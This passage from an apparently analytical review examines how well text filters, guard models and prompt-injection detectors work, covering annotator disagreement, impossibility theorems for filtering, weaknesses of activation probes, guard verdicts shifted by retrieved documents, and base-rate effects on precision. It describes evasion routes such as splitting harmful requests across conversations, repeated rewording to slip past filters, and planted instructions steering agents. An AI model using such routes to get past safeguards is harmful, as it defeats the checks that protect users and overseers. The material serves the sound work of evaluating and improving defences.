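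The operator loses the explanation. LR-Guard can produce one on request, but only after it has reached its verdict, and the component that writes it learned to imitate the teacher's prose. The explanation may therefore be plausible but have little to do with how LR-Guard reached the verdict. LPG gives no reasons, but it does output the number of the rule it predicts the post breaks. A moderator can compare that rule with the post herself, which is a more reliable check than reading the model's reasons.

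## The case that no filter on text alone is enough

Blocklists, trained classifiers and policy-reading models can all judge a text from its words alone. Sceptics think a filter that uses only the words will fall short, however well built. They argue that people disagree about what is hazardous, that the danger depends on the reader, and that authors can change their writing to get past a filter. They also cite mathematical proofs about the limits of filtering.

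These arguments could support the conclusion that no perfect filter exists or the conclusion that no useful filter exists. A perfect filter would never miss hazardous text or flag harmless text, while a useful one would prevent more harm than its mistakes cause. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports a proof that systems like ChatGPT can never be completely safe. That rules out a perfect filter, but an imperfect one can still stop most of the hazardous text it checks.

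### When experts disagree

Researchers score detectors against human labels, and the people who supply the labels disagree. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement after allowing for luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula as

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>,

where D<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement observed and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. If two people each label a share *p* of the texts hazardous, they would disagree by chance on about 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them.

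Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the other. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), an audit of AI-generated images, two people agreed 96% of the time on whether an image was hateful, but alpha was only 0.562. They would have agreed on about 91% of the images if they had assigned the labels at random in the same proportions.

The two specialists who labelled web pages for Mendu and colleagues disagreed on roughly one page in ten. This estimate comes from their alpha of 0.77, which means they disagreed 23% as often as expected by chance. About 34% of the pages were toxic, so the disagreement expected by chance was 2 × 0.34 × 0.66, or 0.45, and the observed disagreement was about 0.23 × 0.45, or 0.10.

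Now suppose one specialist is the detector and the other supplies the correct answers. If both use the toxic label equally often, half of their disagreements are pages that only the second calls toxic. These make up about 5% of all pages, or 15% of the toxic ones, so the first specialist's recall is 0.85. Her precision is also 0.85, because the other half of the disagreements are her false alarms. In general,

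F1 = 1 − (1 − α)(1 − *p*).

The score is lower when hazards are rarer. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 2.1% to 4.1% of pages in large web collections are toxic. If alpha stayed at 0.77 and 3% of pages were toxic, one specialist would score only 0.78 against the other. These figures are approximate, partly because Mendu and colleagues did not report whether alpha measured agreement on the toxic label alone or on all their labels.

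A sceptic might conclude that no detector can do better than 0.85 on these pages, and that GPT-4o, with an F1 of 0.83, has nearly reached the limit. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed more generally that agreement between annotators is roughly an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

The bound is not firm. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to show that a model can agree with an annotator more closely than two annotators agree with each other. Suppose every page has a right answer and the specialists differ only because each makes random slips. Each would then be wrong on about 5.5% of pages. A detector that was always right would disagree with each specialist only on that specialist's errors, and would have an F1 of about 0.92 against either one's labels. It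 could score higher against labels that the specialists had corrected together.

This reply fails if the specialists disagree because they have different ideas of what is toxic, since there is then no single right answer for a detector to find. Disagreements about hate speech often seem to be like this. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a collection of labelled social media posts, and found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, the annotators all considered the post bad and disagreed only about how bad it was, with some choosing "hate speech" and others "offensive".

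A platform that removes both kinds of post can ignore these disputes. The clearest cases also cause the least disagreement. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports that when trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets, their agreement was highest on the most extreme hate speech.

Disagreement therefore rules out a filter that everybody would call perfect. It doesn't show that filters are useless, and it limits human moderators just as much.

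### The reader and the other pages

A calorie table for common foods helps most people plan their meals, but it can make an eating disorder worse in a reader who has one. A detector that receives only the table has to treat both kinds of reader the same way.

However, operators usually know something about their readers as a group. A forum for people recovering from eating disorders could flag calorie tables that a cookery site would allow. If the forum's filter is a model that reads a written policy, this might take one extra sentence in the policy. The tables could still harm some of the cookery site's readers, and nothing in the text would identify those readers.

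The danger can also depend on what other information a reader has. Suppose a runner describes her usual route on one site, mentions on another that she always sets off at six, and posts a photo of her front door on a third. Each post is harmless on its own, but a stalker who finds all three knows where and when to wait for her.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues make the same point about language models in *LLM Censorship* (2023). A user can ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something the model would not have provided in a single answer. A filter that checks each answer separately cannot detect this, because each answer is harmless on its own.

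Glukhov and colleagues themselves give the best reply, which is that the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. In the extreme case, a model that can print the alphabet can supply any dangerous text letter by letter, but only to somebody who already knows what the text says. The risk depends on how much the pieces add to what the user knows, and the researchers think it has to be assessed case by case. An operator might be able to block the one piece that is hard to find elsewhere.

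This reply is weaker when a program assembles the pieces. Glukhov and colleagues note that a tool such as an email system might combine several permitted instructions into a harmful action, even if no user knew how to.

A filter that checks one page at a time cannot detect a hazard that exists only in the combination of several pages. It can still catch pages that are hazardous by themselves. Giving the filter a user's whole history would help, at least until the user spreads the requests over several accounts.

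### Authors who adapt

Researchers often test a detector on texts whose authors had never encountered it. Once it is in use, people whose texts it blocks can change their writing and try again. Glukhov and colleagues compare this to detecting malicious software, whose authors try to avoid being caught. A detector's recall may therefore be much higher on a fixed test than against people trying to evade it.

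Repeated attempts help even an unskilled author get past a filter. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, somebody who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of getting at least one text through. An author who learns from each failure would have a better chance.

On the other hand, adapting to a filter takes time, and many writers don't bother. Many of the prompt injections that Google found on the web were pranks. Someone insulting a stranger also has to write something the stranger will understand, which limits how much he can disguise it. Operators can respond too, by retraining a classifier or rewriting a policy. Glukhov and colleagues accept that better learned detectors make evasion harder.

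How much adaptation matters depends on the harm a single success can do. If 1,000 people each post one insult, a filter that stops 990 of them prevents most of the harm. But when one text could help somebody cause a disaster, a determined author needs to succeed only once, and a filter that allows unlimited attempts may give little protection. For the most severe hazards, this argument therefore comes close to showing that no text filter is useful by itself.

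### What the theorems prove

Glukhov and colleagues make two theoretical claims. The first is that no filter can correctly decide, for every possible computer program, whether its behaviour is acceptable. The theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of unlimited length, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it does not strictly apply to real computers.

They also claim that a filter that checks only a model's output must allow everything or nothing. They assume that the model can rewrite its output in any reversible way a user requests, and that the filter has no information about which rewritings the user can reverse.

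The second claim also depends on a very strict standard, under which a text counts as forbidden if some user might be able to turn it into a forbidden one. Even "See you on Tuesday" is suspect by that standard, since two people could have agreed on a secret meaning for it. An operator who cares about what a text probably means has no reason to accept that standard. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that checks what the user asked for as well as the text.

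Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters on language models' prompts and outputs. They proved that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model that also responds to harmful prompts no filter can tell apart from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot inspect its internals, and that some cryptographic puzzles cannot be solved in less than a set amount of computing time.

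According to the theorem about outputs, a model can produce harmful outputs that a filter can't distinguish from harmless ones. Within limits, this holds even for filters that use more computation than the model. The result requires both the puzzles and a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can check directly. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients.

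The main objection is that these theorems show only that filters fail on some models. Ball and colleagues built such a model for their proof, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. The proof doesn't establish whether any model in ordinary use behaves this way. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body's filter should work on every model, and that weaknesses which look artificial in theory have led to real attacks. In 2016, somebody exploited one to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network.

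The assumption about speed is realistic. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a later version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) point out that guard models are usually far smaller than the models they protect, because a large one would be slow and expensive. The theorem about prompts would not apply if an operator ran a filter as powerful as the model itself, but the earlier version raises the question of how anyone would make sure that such a filter was safe.

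That theorem also applies only if the reader can do more computation than the filter. An AI agent might do so, but a person scrolling through posts will not spend hours decoding one. The theorem is therefore more relevant to text aimed at AI systems than to hate or bullying aimed at people.

These results support the claim that no perfect filter exists. They can't show that filters are useless, because none of them estimates how often a filter would fail on the texts people actually write.

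### What sceptics would add

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that filtering is a security problem, in which an operator expects some attacks to succeed and tries to limit the damage. They recommend monitoring users and giving trusted and untrusted sources different access permissions.

Account information can help separate a friend's joking "I will kill you" from a stalker's threat, for example by showing whether the two people have exchanged friendly messages for years or the sender opened the account that morning. Limiting the number of blocked attempts would also help against persistent authors. In the example above, someone with only five attempts would have about a 5% chance of getting a text past the filter, instead of 63%. But monitoring intrudes on people's privacy, and many new accounts belong to honest people.

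An operator can restrict what an AI agent may do after it opens an untrusted page. A travel-booking agent could read hotel reviews freely but need the user's approval before paying for a room or sending an email. This protection doesn't depend on detecting an instruction planted in a review. But a planted review could still steer the agent towards a bad hotel, and frequent requests for approval would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent.

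Human review has the best evidence behind it. Tonneau and colleagues studied tweets from a single day in September 2022, before Twitter changed owners. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and about 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months later. None of the classifiers the researchers tested had both high precision and high recall at any threshold, and GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision, so none of them was accurate enough to delete tweets automatically.

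The same classifiers were much better at ranking tweets for people to review. About half the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%. Out of 100,000 tweets, 290 of them hateful, a team that read the 3,200 with the highest scores would find roughly 145 hateful ones, or about one in every 22 they read. If they picked tweets at random, they would find about one in 345.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators reviewing tweets in order of a combined score for predicted hatefulness and early engagement, highest first. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this would have prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hate, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, at a wage of $20 an hour. For all eight languages, it would have cost 7.9%. The researchers conclude that so much hate stayed online because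 of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. The simulation covers only one platform and one kind of hazard, but it is strong evidence that a detector too inaccurate to act alone can still be useful.

Human review is less practical for AI agents, because moderators can't read every page an agent opens before it acts.

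## Whether learned detectors respond to meaning or to wording

A trained classifier, or a model that reads a written policy, may recognise hazardous text unlike anything in its training data. Or it may have learned only the equivalent of a word list, with thousands of weighted clues instead of a few hundred terms, and fail on text where the clues are new. Both kinds of detector would do well on familiar text, so a high score there can't show which kind is being tested.

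A more revealing test is to change a text's meaning while keeping nearly all of its words. The table shows four pieces of advice for new drivers.

| | "... wear a seat belt." | "... text at the wheel." |
|---|---|---|
| "Always ..." | Harmless | Hazardous |
| "Never ..." | Hazardous | Harmless |

A detector that adds up a weight for each word, as naive Bayes in effect does, can't label all four sentences correctly. Together, the two hazardous sentences contain exactly the same words as the two harmless ones, so the two pairs have the same total score. To label all four correctly, the detector would have to score both hazardous sentences above the threshold and both harmless ones below it, which would give the hazardous pair a higher total.

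Such a detector does even worse on a combination missing from its training examples. Suppose it has learned from every sentence except "Always text at the wheel". It gives the harmless sentences "Always wear a seat belt" and "Never text at the wheel" a score of 0, and "Never wear a seat belt" a score of 1. The words of the missing sentence are those of the two harmless sentences minus those of the hazardous one, so its score is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the detector rates it as safer than either harmless sentence.

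A language model has probably learned from general text that texting while driving is dangerous. A detector built on that model could therefore classify the missing sentence correctly without a labelled example, if it uses what the model has learned.

### Probes that learned the form of a question

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues argue that probes do not respond to a prompt's meaning. They trained probes on the activations of seven language models from three families, taken at the last token of each prompt.

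Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with one collection of harmless prompts. When the test prompts came from the same two collections, the probes were right more than 98% of the time.

For the unfamiliar test, the researchers trained the probes on harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on two new harmful collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and a new harmless one, Dolly. The table gives the percentage of prompts that some of the probes labelled correctly.

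| Language model | Harmful training set | Familiar prompts | AdvBench | HarmBench | Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 34.2 | 29.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 41.7 | 29.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 43.4 | 30.5 | 84.0 |

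The best probe caught 43.4% of unfamiliar harmful prompts. Larger language models did not help. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama did much worse than the one on the 8-billion-parameter version.

To investigate what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on counts of words and short word sequences. These classifiers were right between 84% and 100% of the time on familiar data, and usually more than 95%. Counting words was therefore enough to do well on the familiar test. This doesn't prove that the probes did nothing more, since a probe that detected meaning could also do well on it.

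The next experiment, which is better evidence, used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, a question about making something dangerous became "How to make a bread". The probes should have labelled these rewrites harmless, but they flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful.

GPT-4o then reworded the harmless rewrites to change their instruction-like form. The probes now classified between 83% and 100% of them as harmless. The content was harmless in both versions, so sentence form seems to explain most of the change in the probes' results.

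Finally, the researchers tested the probes on the harmless questions in the XSTest prompt set, which use alarming words innocently, as in "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned two superficial patterns, the form of an instruction and the presence of trigger words. The evidence for trigger words is weaker, because the question about the Python process has both an alarming word and the "How to" form. The probes also tended to flag the bread question, which has the same form but no alarming word, so the form alone could explain both results. A clearer test would put alarming words in a different kind of sentence, such as a news report that a storm had killed two people.

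The researchers also did not report how the probes classified harmful prompts that GPT-4o had reworded in the same way. That result would have shown whether the probes had learned something about harm or only about form.

Changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference. Probes on early, middle and late layers all did badly on unfamiliar prompts, and two other types of classifier also flagged most of the harmless rewrites. A probe on the first layer, where a model has hardly begun to combine words with their context, still scored between 94% and 98% on familiar prompts. This is further evidence that the test on familiar prompts required little understanding.

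When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers infer that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this understanding, but they report these scores only for the original prompts, not for the harmless rewrites or XSTest. These public collections may also have been in the models' training data. On these prompts, asking a model works much better than probing it, but the model could still be relying partly on wording.

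### Whether the training data was to blame

The harmful and harmless training examples differed in form as well as content. Alpaca, the harmless set, contains general instructions, while the harmful sets are largely questions about forbidden things. Training only reduces errors on the examples provided, so a detector could learn a rule about form instead of a rule about harm if both were equally accurate on those examples.

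The problem may therefore lie more with the training examples than with the method. OpenAI's moderation team had a similar problem and added examples in which a suspicious phrase did not predict the label. Wang and colleagues already had suitable examples in their harmless rewrites, but they did not report training a probe with those rewrites labelled as harmless. Such a probe could no longer succeed by recognising the form.

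Fomin used more varied training data, training each probe on all his datasets except the one he tested it on. Like Wang and colleagues, he used the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and tested on HarmBench. Wang and colleagues' probes caught 29% of the HarmBench prompts after training on BeaverTailsEval and 7.5% after training on ForbiddenQuestions. Fomin's caught 43%, or 65% when he took the activations from a slightly later token. His probes' accuracy averaged about 82% across all the left-out datasets. The varied examples seem to have helped a great deal, though the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

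They did not solve the problem. To find out how much his classifiers still relied on particular datasets, Fomin used a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each of which ideally represents one concept. He then measured how well each feature kept its weight in the classifier when he removed a dataset from training:

retention = the lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight without that dataset) / (weight with all of them).

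Suppose a feature that responds to email formatting has a weight of −2.0 when the classifier is trained on all the datasets, but only −0.2 when the collection of harmless office emails is left out. A negative weight makes a text look safer. The feature's retention is 0.1, which suggests that the classifier had mainly used it to recognise that collection. Fomin classed between 28% and 44% of the most influential features as shortcuts of this kind, depending on the language model.

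That share may overstate how many clues are useless. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, removing that dataset will also reduce the weight of a genuine sign of that attack.

The losses on unfamiliar data are harder to dismiss. Recognising the source is less useful on datasets that contain a substantial share of both malicious and harmless text, but even on five such datasets, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data was 12.5 percentage points. Fomin also tried several standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight and training the classifier to ignore which dataset a text came from, but none closed the gap.

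Wang and colleagues found a real weakness, but their narrow training sets made it look worse than it has to be, and the probes in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ perform better. Asking a language model directly does not always work better than using a probe. At the same false positive rate, Fomin's probes caught more of the attacks hidden in material that an agent reads than Llama-3.1-8B did as a judge. A model may recognise an openly harmful request much more easily than a planted instruction.

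### Safe concepts that are unsafe together

If the argument against word lists is right, a detector will have trouble with new combinations of familiar things. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this for image generation in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*. They collected 51 pairs of concepts that are harmless separately but can form a harmful picture together, such as a syringe and white powder, which suggest drug use.

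The researchers trained two image detectors, MultiHeaded and PerspectiveVision, on examples of these pairs. In one test, they split the examples at random, so pictures of the same pair could appear in both training and testing. In another, they trained on half the pairs and tested on the rest. The table gives recall as a percentage.

| Detector | Before training on pairs | Same pairs in training and test | New pairs in test |
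|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21.5 | 90.6 | 68.3 |
| PerspectiveVision | 24.7 | 84.9 | 69.9 |

On new pairs, MultiHeaded lost 22 points and PerspectiveVision lost 15, and Zhang and colleagues emphasise these losses. But MultiHeaded kept about two-thirds of its improvement from training, and PerspectiveVision kept three-quarters. A detector that had only memorised its training pairs would have kept none.

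A model could also achieve higher recall on new pairs by flagging more pictures of every kind. MultiHeaded's F1 fell from 77.5 to 57.7 on new pairs. Given its recall, this implies that its precision fell from about 0.68 to 0.50, so about half of its flags on new pairs were false alarms.

The split between pairs also didn't isolate a detector's ability to combine concepts. The separate concepts in a test pair did not have to appear in training, so a detector might fail because it had never been shown a syringe, rather than because it couldn't connect the syringe with the powder. On the other hand, the 51 pairs belong to only six categories of harm, so most of the test pairs probably had related pairs in the training set.

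The results may not carry over to text, because both detectors judge finished pictures. The researchers also tested one filter that reads the prompt, without training it on the pairs. Its recall was 83%, far above that of any single image filter they tried. Judging from its other scores, it also flagged about 35% of the safe examples. The prompts were written by language models instructed to bring out the harm, which may have left clues in the wording that an ordinary user's prompt would lack.

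### Harmless documents around a harmful request

Context can change the meaning of a sentence, as when someone quotes a threat while reporting it to the police. But putting an encyclopaedia article next to a harmful request doesn't make the request harmless, so a detector that responds to meaning should classify the request the same way with or without the article.

Chatbots often process a user's question together with other text. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a program finds documents related to the question and adds them to the language model's input. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how added documents affect five detectors: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, prompted to act as guards. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions and added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each.

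The passages changed an average of 10.9% of the verdicts on users' questions, ranging from 3% to 24%. About 72% of the changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the most easily affected, and 90% of its changes were for the worse.

The detectors were somewhat more consistent when they judged a chatbot's answer instead of the question. Adding the passages to their input changed 8.4% of these verdicts. The answers had no official labels, so the researchers labelled 150 of the changed cases themselves. In 64% of these, the detector had been right before the passages were added.

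The researchers then tried 1,569 harmless questions, many chosen for their alarming words. About 14% of the verdicts changed, but this time two-thirds of the changes were corrections. Harmless passages therefore seem to push verdicts towards "safe" whatever the question, which reduces false alarms but also hides real hazards. A weighted word list would behave similarly, because more harmless words would dilute the suspicious ones. They suggest another possible cause, which is that added complexity makes the models less certain and that the models default to "safe" when uncertain.

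The length of the added text was probably not the main cause, because a single passage changed many verdicts and further passages changed few more. Irrelevant passages also changed verdicts. Compared with relevant passages, random Wikipedia passages changed fewer verdicts on users' questions for three of the detectors and more for the other two.

More reasoning helped only slightly. At its high reasoning setting, the larger gpt-oss model changed its verdict about 0.5 percentage points less often on questions and 1.5 points less often on answers. Telling the detectors to ignore any added documents reduced the number of changed verdicts in most cases, but for four of the five detectors, a larger share of the changed verdicts on users' questions were errors.

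The problem matters for web pages because thousands of harmless words may surround a hazardous paragraph. Judging each paragraph separately would reduce the influence of the harmless text, but the detector might then miss a sentence in another paragraph that shows a threat is a quotation.

### New formats and new sources

The same hazard can also appear in different kinds of documents. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to reveal a customer's private data, or an agent might reveal it during a long task. A guard model trained on chat messages may detect only the request.

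In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this with more varied training. They had a language model turn each of 1,000 cases from public safety datasets into longer conversations and records of agents at work, then retrained a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters on these versions and the original prompts or replies. They also trained the model to form similar internal representations of different versions of the same case, and to be less confident when its verdicts on those versions disagreed.

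The researchers tested the resulting model, UniGuard, on three benchmarks it had not been trained on. ATBench contains records of agents' actions in an unfamiliar format. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench require the model to apply a policy supplied with the text. The table gives F1 scores.

| Version of the model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard model | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
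| Retrained on the varied cases only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| UniGuard, with both techniques | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

UniGuard scored an average of 45 points higher than the original model, and training on varied cases alone accounts for about 32 of those points. This supports the view that narrow training examples are a large part of the problem. UniGuard also performed almost as well as the original model on ordinary prompts and replies.

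Pham and colleagues also measured whether the model's internal representations grouped texts by case or by format. For each text, they found the other text with the most similar representation. This was another version of the same case 3% of the time in the original model and 43% of the time in UniGuard, the retrained model. UniGuard still groups most texts in some other way, but it depends much less on format than the original model does.

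A detector that flags every text has an F1 of 2*b*/(1 + *b*), where *b* is the fraction of test texts that are hazardous. If half the texts are hazardous, its F1 is 66.7%, about the same as UniGuard's scores on two of the benchmarks. A false positive rate would show whether UniGuard did better than flagging everything. ATBench was unfamiliar to UniGuard mainly in its format, because UniGuard had been trained on other records of agents. Pham and colleagues do not claim that their method works for new subjects or new kinds of hazard.

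Prompted language models also lose accuracy on text from new sources. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, gave Llama-3-8B 48 labelled examples in its prompt and asked it to detect abusive, spam or negative posts. Its F1 was 88.7% on standard test sets but 79.5% on posts from Mastodon, a social network. When the researchers replaced the examples with Mastodon posts and added reasons for the labels, F1 rose to 87.5%. This required no retraining, but someone had to label posts from the new source.

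*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 new ones. One model's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The smallest drop was 6.5 points.

### Planted instructions in unfamiliar documents

Some prompt-injection detectors seem to work very well even when the surrounding text is unlike the text they were trained on. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector, DeFuse, whose harmless training examples all came from one collection of office emails. The researchers tested it on other collections, including Wikipedia articles and web pages from C4. Half the test documents were clean, and half had an instruction planted in the middle.

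On 100-word extracts, DeFuse had an AUC of at least 0.9996 on every unfamiliar collection. This means it almost always scored documents with a planted instruction higher than clean ones, even though it had trained only on emails.

This test changed the text around the planted instructions, and the researchers tested new attack wordings separately, so a detector could do well here by learning how the planted instructions are usually phrased. Finding an instruction is also easier in 100 words than on a web page with several thousand.

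A harder test would leave whole kinds of website or attack out of the training data. Chen and colleagues' collection would suit this, since it has twelve kinds of website, 24 kinds of attack and 18 positions on the page. Researchers could, for example, train a detector on everything except forums and then test it only on forums. They could also leave out one kind of attack wherever it occurs. The high F1 of Chen and colleagues' small detector doesn't show how well it would do on such tests, because it trained on pages from the same collection.

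### A fair test for unfamiliar pages

An operator wants to know how well a detector will work on pages that nobody has collected yet, and testing it on a random split of existing pages can't show that.

All pages from a site should therefore go into the same set, either training or test, and so should any copies of those pages on other sites. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) applies this principle to prompt injections by keeping every rewording of an original text in the same part of the data.

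Testers also need to know what data a detector was trained on, which its developers may not have published. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) describes an audit of the only two detectors whose developers had released enough data to check. The researchers searched the training data for the opening characters of each test attack. This finds only exact copies, so the real overlap between the training and test data could be larger.

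Using pages written after the detector's training data ended avoids much of this uncertainty. If the detector contains a language model, the pages should also be newer than that model's training data. Recent pages are useful for another reason, which is that they contain new slang and fashions, such as a dare nobody had heard of a year earlier.

Testing on a new type of hazard requires more care. Suppose researchers train a classifier on hate and fraud, then test it on dangerous dares. If it misses them, it may have failed to generalise, or its training may not have indicated that its operator objects to dares. A fairer test would train it on several kinds of dangerous dare and test it on another kind. With a policy-reading model, researchers can supply a definition of the new hazard, as SafePyramid does in its tests with invented concepts.

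The test should also include new combinations of words. As the seat belt example suggests, both parts of each combination should be common in the training pages but never appear together there. Unlike the test with image concepts, this would separate trouble with unfamiliar words from trouble with unfamiliar combinations. The test should include harmless combinations as well as hazardous ones, so that a detector can't succeed by flagging everything new.

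Evaluations should score detectors separately on harmless pages that contain alarming words. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses two unfamiliar test sets for prompt injection, only one of which includes harmless texts chosen to look like attacks. An average over both sets could hide the fact that a detector flags every article about computer security.

The testers should choose the threshold before they look at the unfamiliar pages, because picking the best threshold for each new dataset requires labels that an operator would not have. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation that set one threshold at a low false positive rate and kept it for every dataset.

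Finally, people should label pages drawn at random from the test sites, rather than pages chosen by a detector. Otherwise, the test will leave out the hazards that the detector misses, as happened with the web pages in the biology blocklist's test.

Random sampling is practical for some hazards. If 3% of pages are toxic, which is within the range that Mendu and colleagues estimated, 10,000 random pages will contain about 300 toxic ones. If a detector catches 80% of those, the margin of error on its recall is about 4.5 percentage points. At two minutes a page, one person could label the sample in about 330 hours.

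The same method would not work for planted instructions, because they are too rare. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on about one page for every 100,000 web addresses they analysed, so a random sample of 10,000 addresses would probably contain none. Testers could plant instructions in random pages themselves, but the result would then depend on how well they imitated real attackers.

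They could also borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one search finds 100 pages with injections and a very different search finds 80, with 40 pages in common. The second search has found 40% of the pages from the first. If it has also found 40% of all the pages with injections, there are about 80 / 0.4 = 200 in total, of which the two searches together have found 140. They could then measure a detector's recall against the estimated 200. But if both searches tend to miss the same well-hidden instructions, the true total will be higher.

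## Errors and cost when millions of pages are checked

Hazardous pages are so rare on the open web that even a detector with excellent test scores can flag far more harmless pages than hazardous ones. The detectors that make the fewest mistakes also tend to cost the most to run.

### How rare hazards lower precision

Suppose an operator checks a million pages, of which 100 are hazardous, using a detector with a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector finds 98 of the hazardous pages. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless pages, or 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is 98 / (98 + 9,999), or slightly less than 1%. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flagged page would need about 337 hours to find those 98 pages.

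If *b* is the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

precision = *bR* / [*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*].

The table applies this formula to the same detector at different base rates.

| Hazardous pages | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

The top row matches the prompt-injection test by Chen and colleagues, and the bottom row is close to the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web.

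Better recall would hardly help, since a detector that caught every hazard would find only two more pages in the million. The false positive rate matters much more. It would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, or one harmless page in 10,000, for half the flags to be correct.

Few tests are large enough to show that a detector's false positive rate is below one in 10,000. If a detector wrongly flags none of *n* harmless test pages, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A test would therefore need about 30,000 harmless pages, with no false alarms, to show a rate that low. Chen and colleagues' test has only 9,175.

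Their data also give a rough idea of the classifier's precision in live use. Over about a year, the classifier in their browser agent flagged around 603,000 pages. The researchers added pages that matched the agent's hand-written patterns and removed duplicates, which left 1.09 million candidates. Only 58,036 of these, or 5.3%, received enough votes from three language models to count as injections. Even if the classifier had flagged all the confirmed pages, its precision would have been only about 10%. The voting may have rejected some real injections, but it would have to have rejected a great many for the precision to be much higher.

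### Dangerous topics are more common than dangerous pages

Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to estimate how common toxic and topical pages are in three large web collections. From their estimates, we can calculate the precision of a hypothetical detector that flags every page about a dangerous subject and no others, but can't tell whether a page promotes a harm or merely discusses it.

| Collection | Toxic pages | Topical pages | Precision of the topic detector |
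|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 55% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 24% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 27% |

In C4 and FineWeb, about three-quarters of this detector's flags would be false alarms, even though it never gets a page's subject wrong. Both collections were filtered from the raw web, and they have a higher share of news, health and legal pages than Common Crawl. Filtering a collection can therefore make the remaining hazardous text harder to detect by topic.

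The topic detector's precision also depends on the type of harm. For sexual content in Common Crawl, 2.2% of pages are toxic and 0.5% are topical, so its precision would be about 81%. For hate and violence in FineWeb, 0.3% are toxic and 3.5% are topical, so its precision would be about 8%. A detector that works mainly by recognising subjects, as many word lists do, should therefore do much better on pornography than on hate.

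The prevalence figures are uncertain because hazards are rare. GPT-4o's precision and recall on the pages that specialists labelled imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the non-toxic ones as toxic. Its false-alarm rate on random web pages must have been lower, because it flagged no more than 4.1% of the pages in any collection. But if it wrongly flagged even 1% of the non-toxic pages in C4, nearly half of the pages it flagged there were false alarms.

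### How long pages multiply errors

Many detectors can process only a limited amount of text at once, so operators split long pages into chunks and flag a page if the detector flags any chunk. O'Brien and colleagues did this with long documents when they filtered biology out of their training data. If the false positive rate for a chunk is *F* and errors in different chunks are independent, the rate for a harmless page with *n* chunks is

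1 − (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

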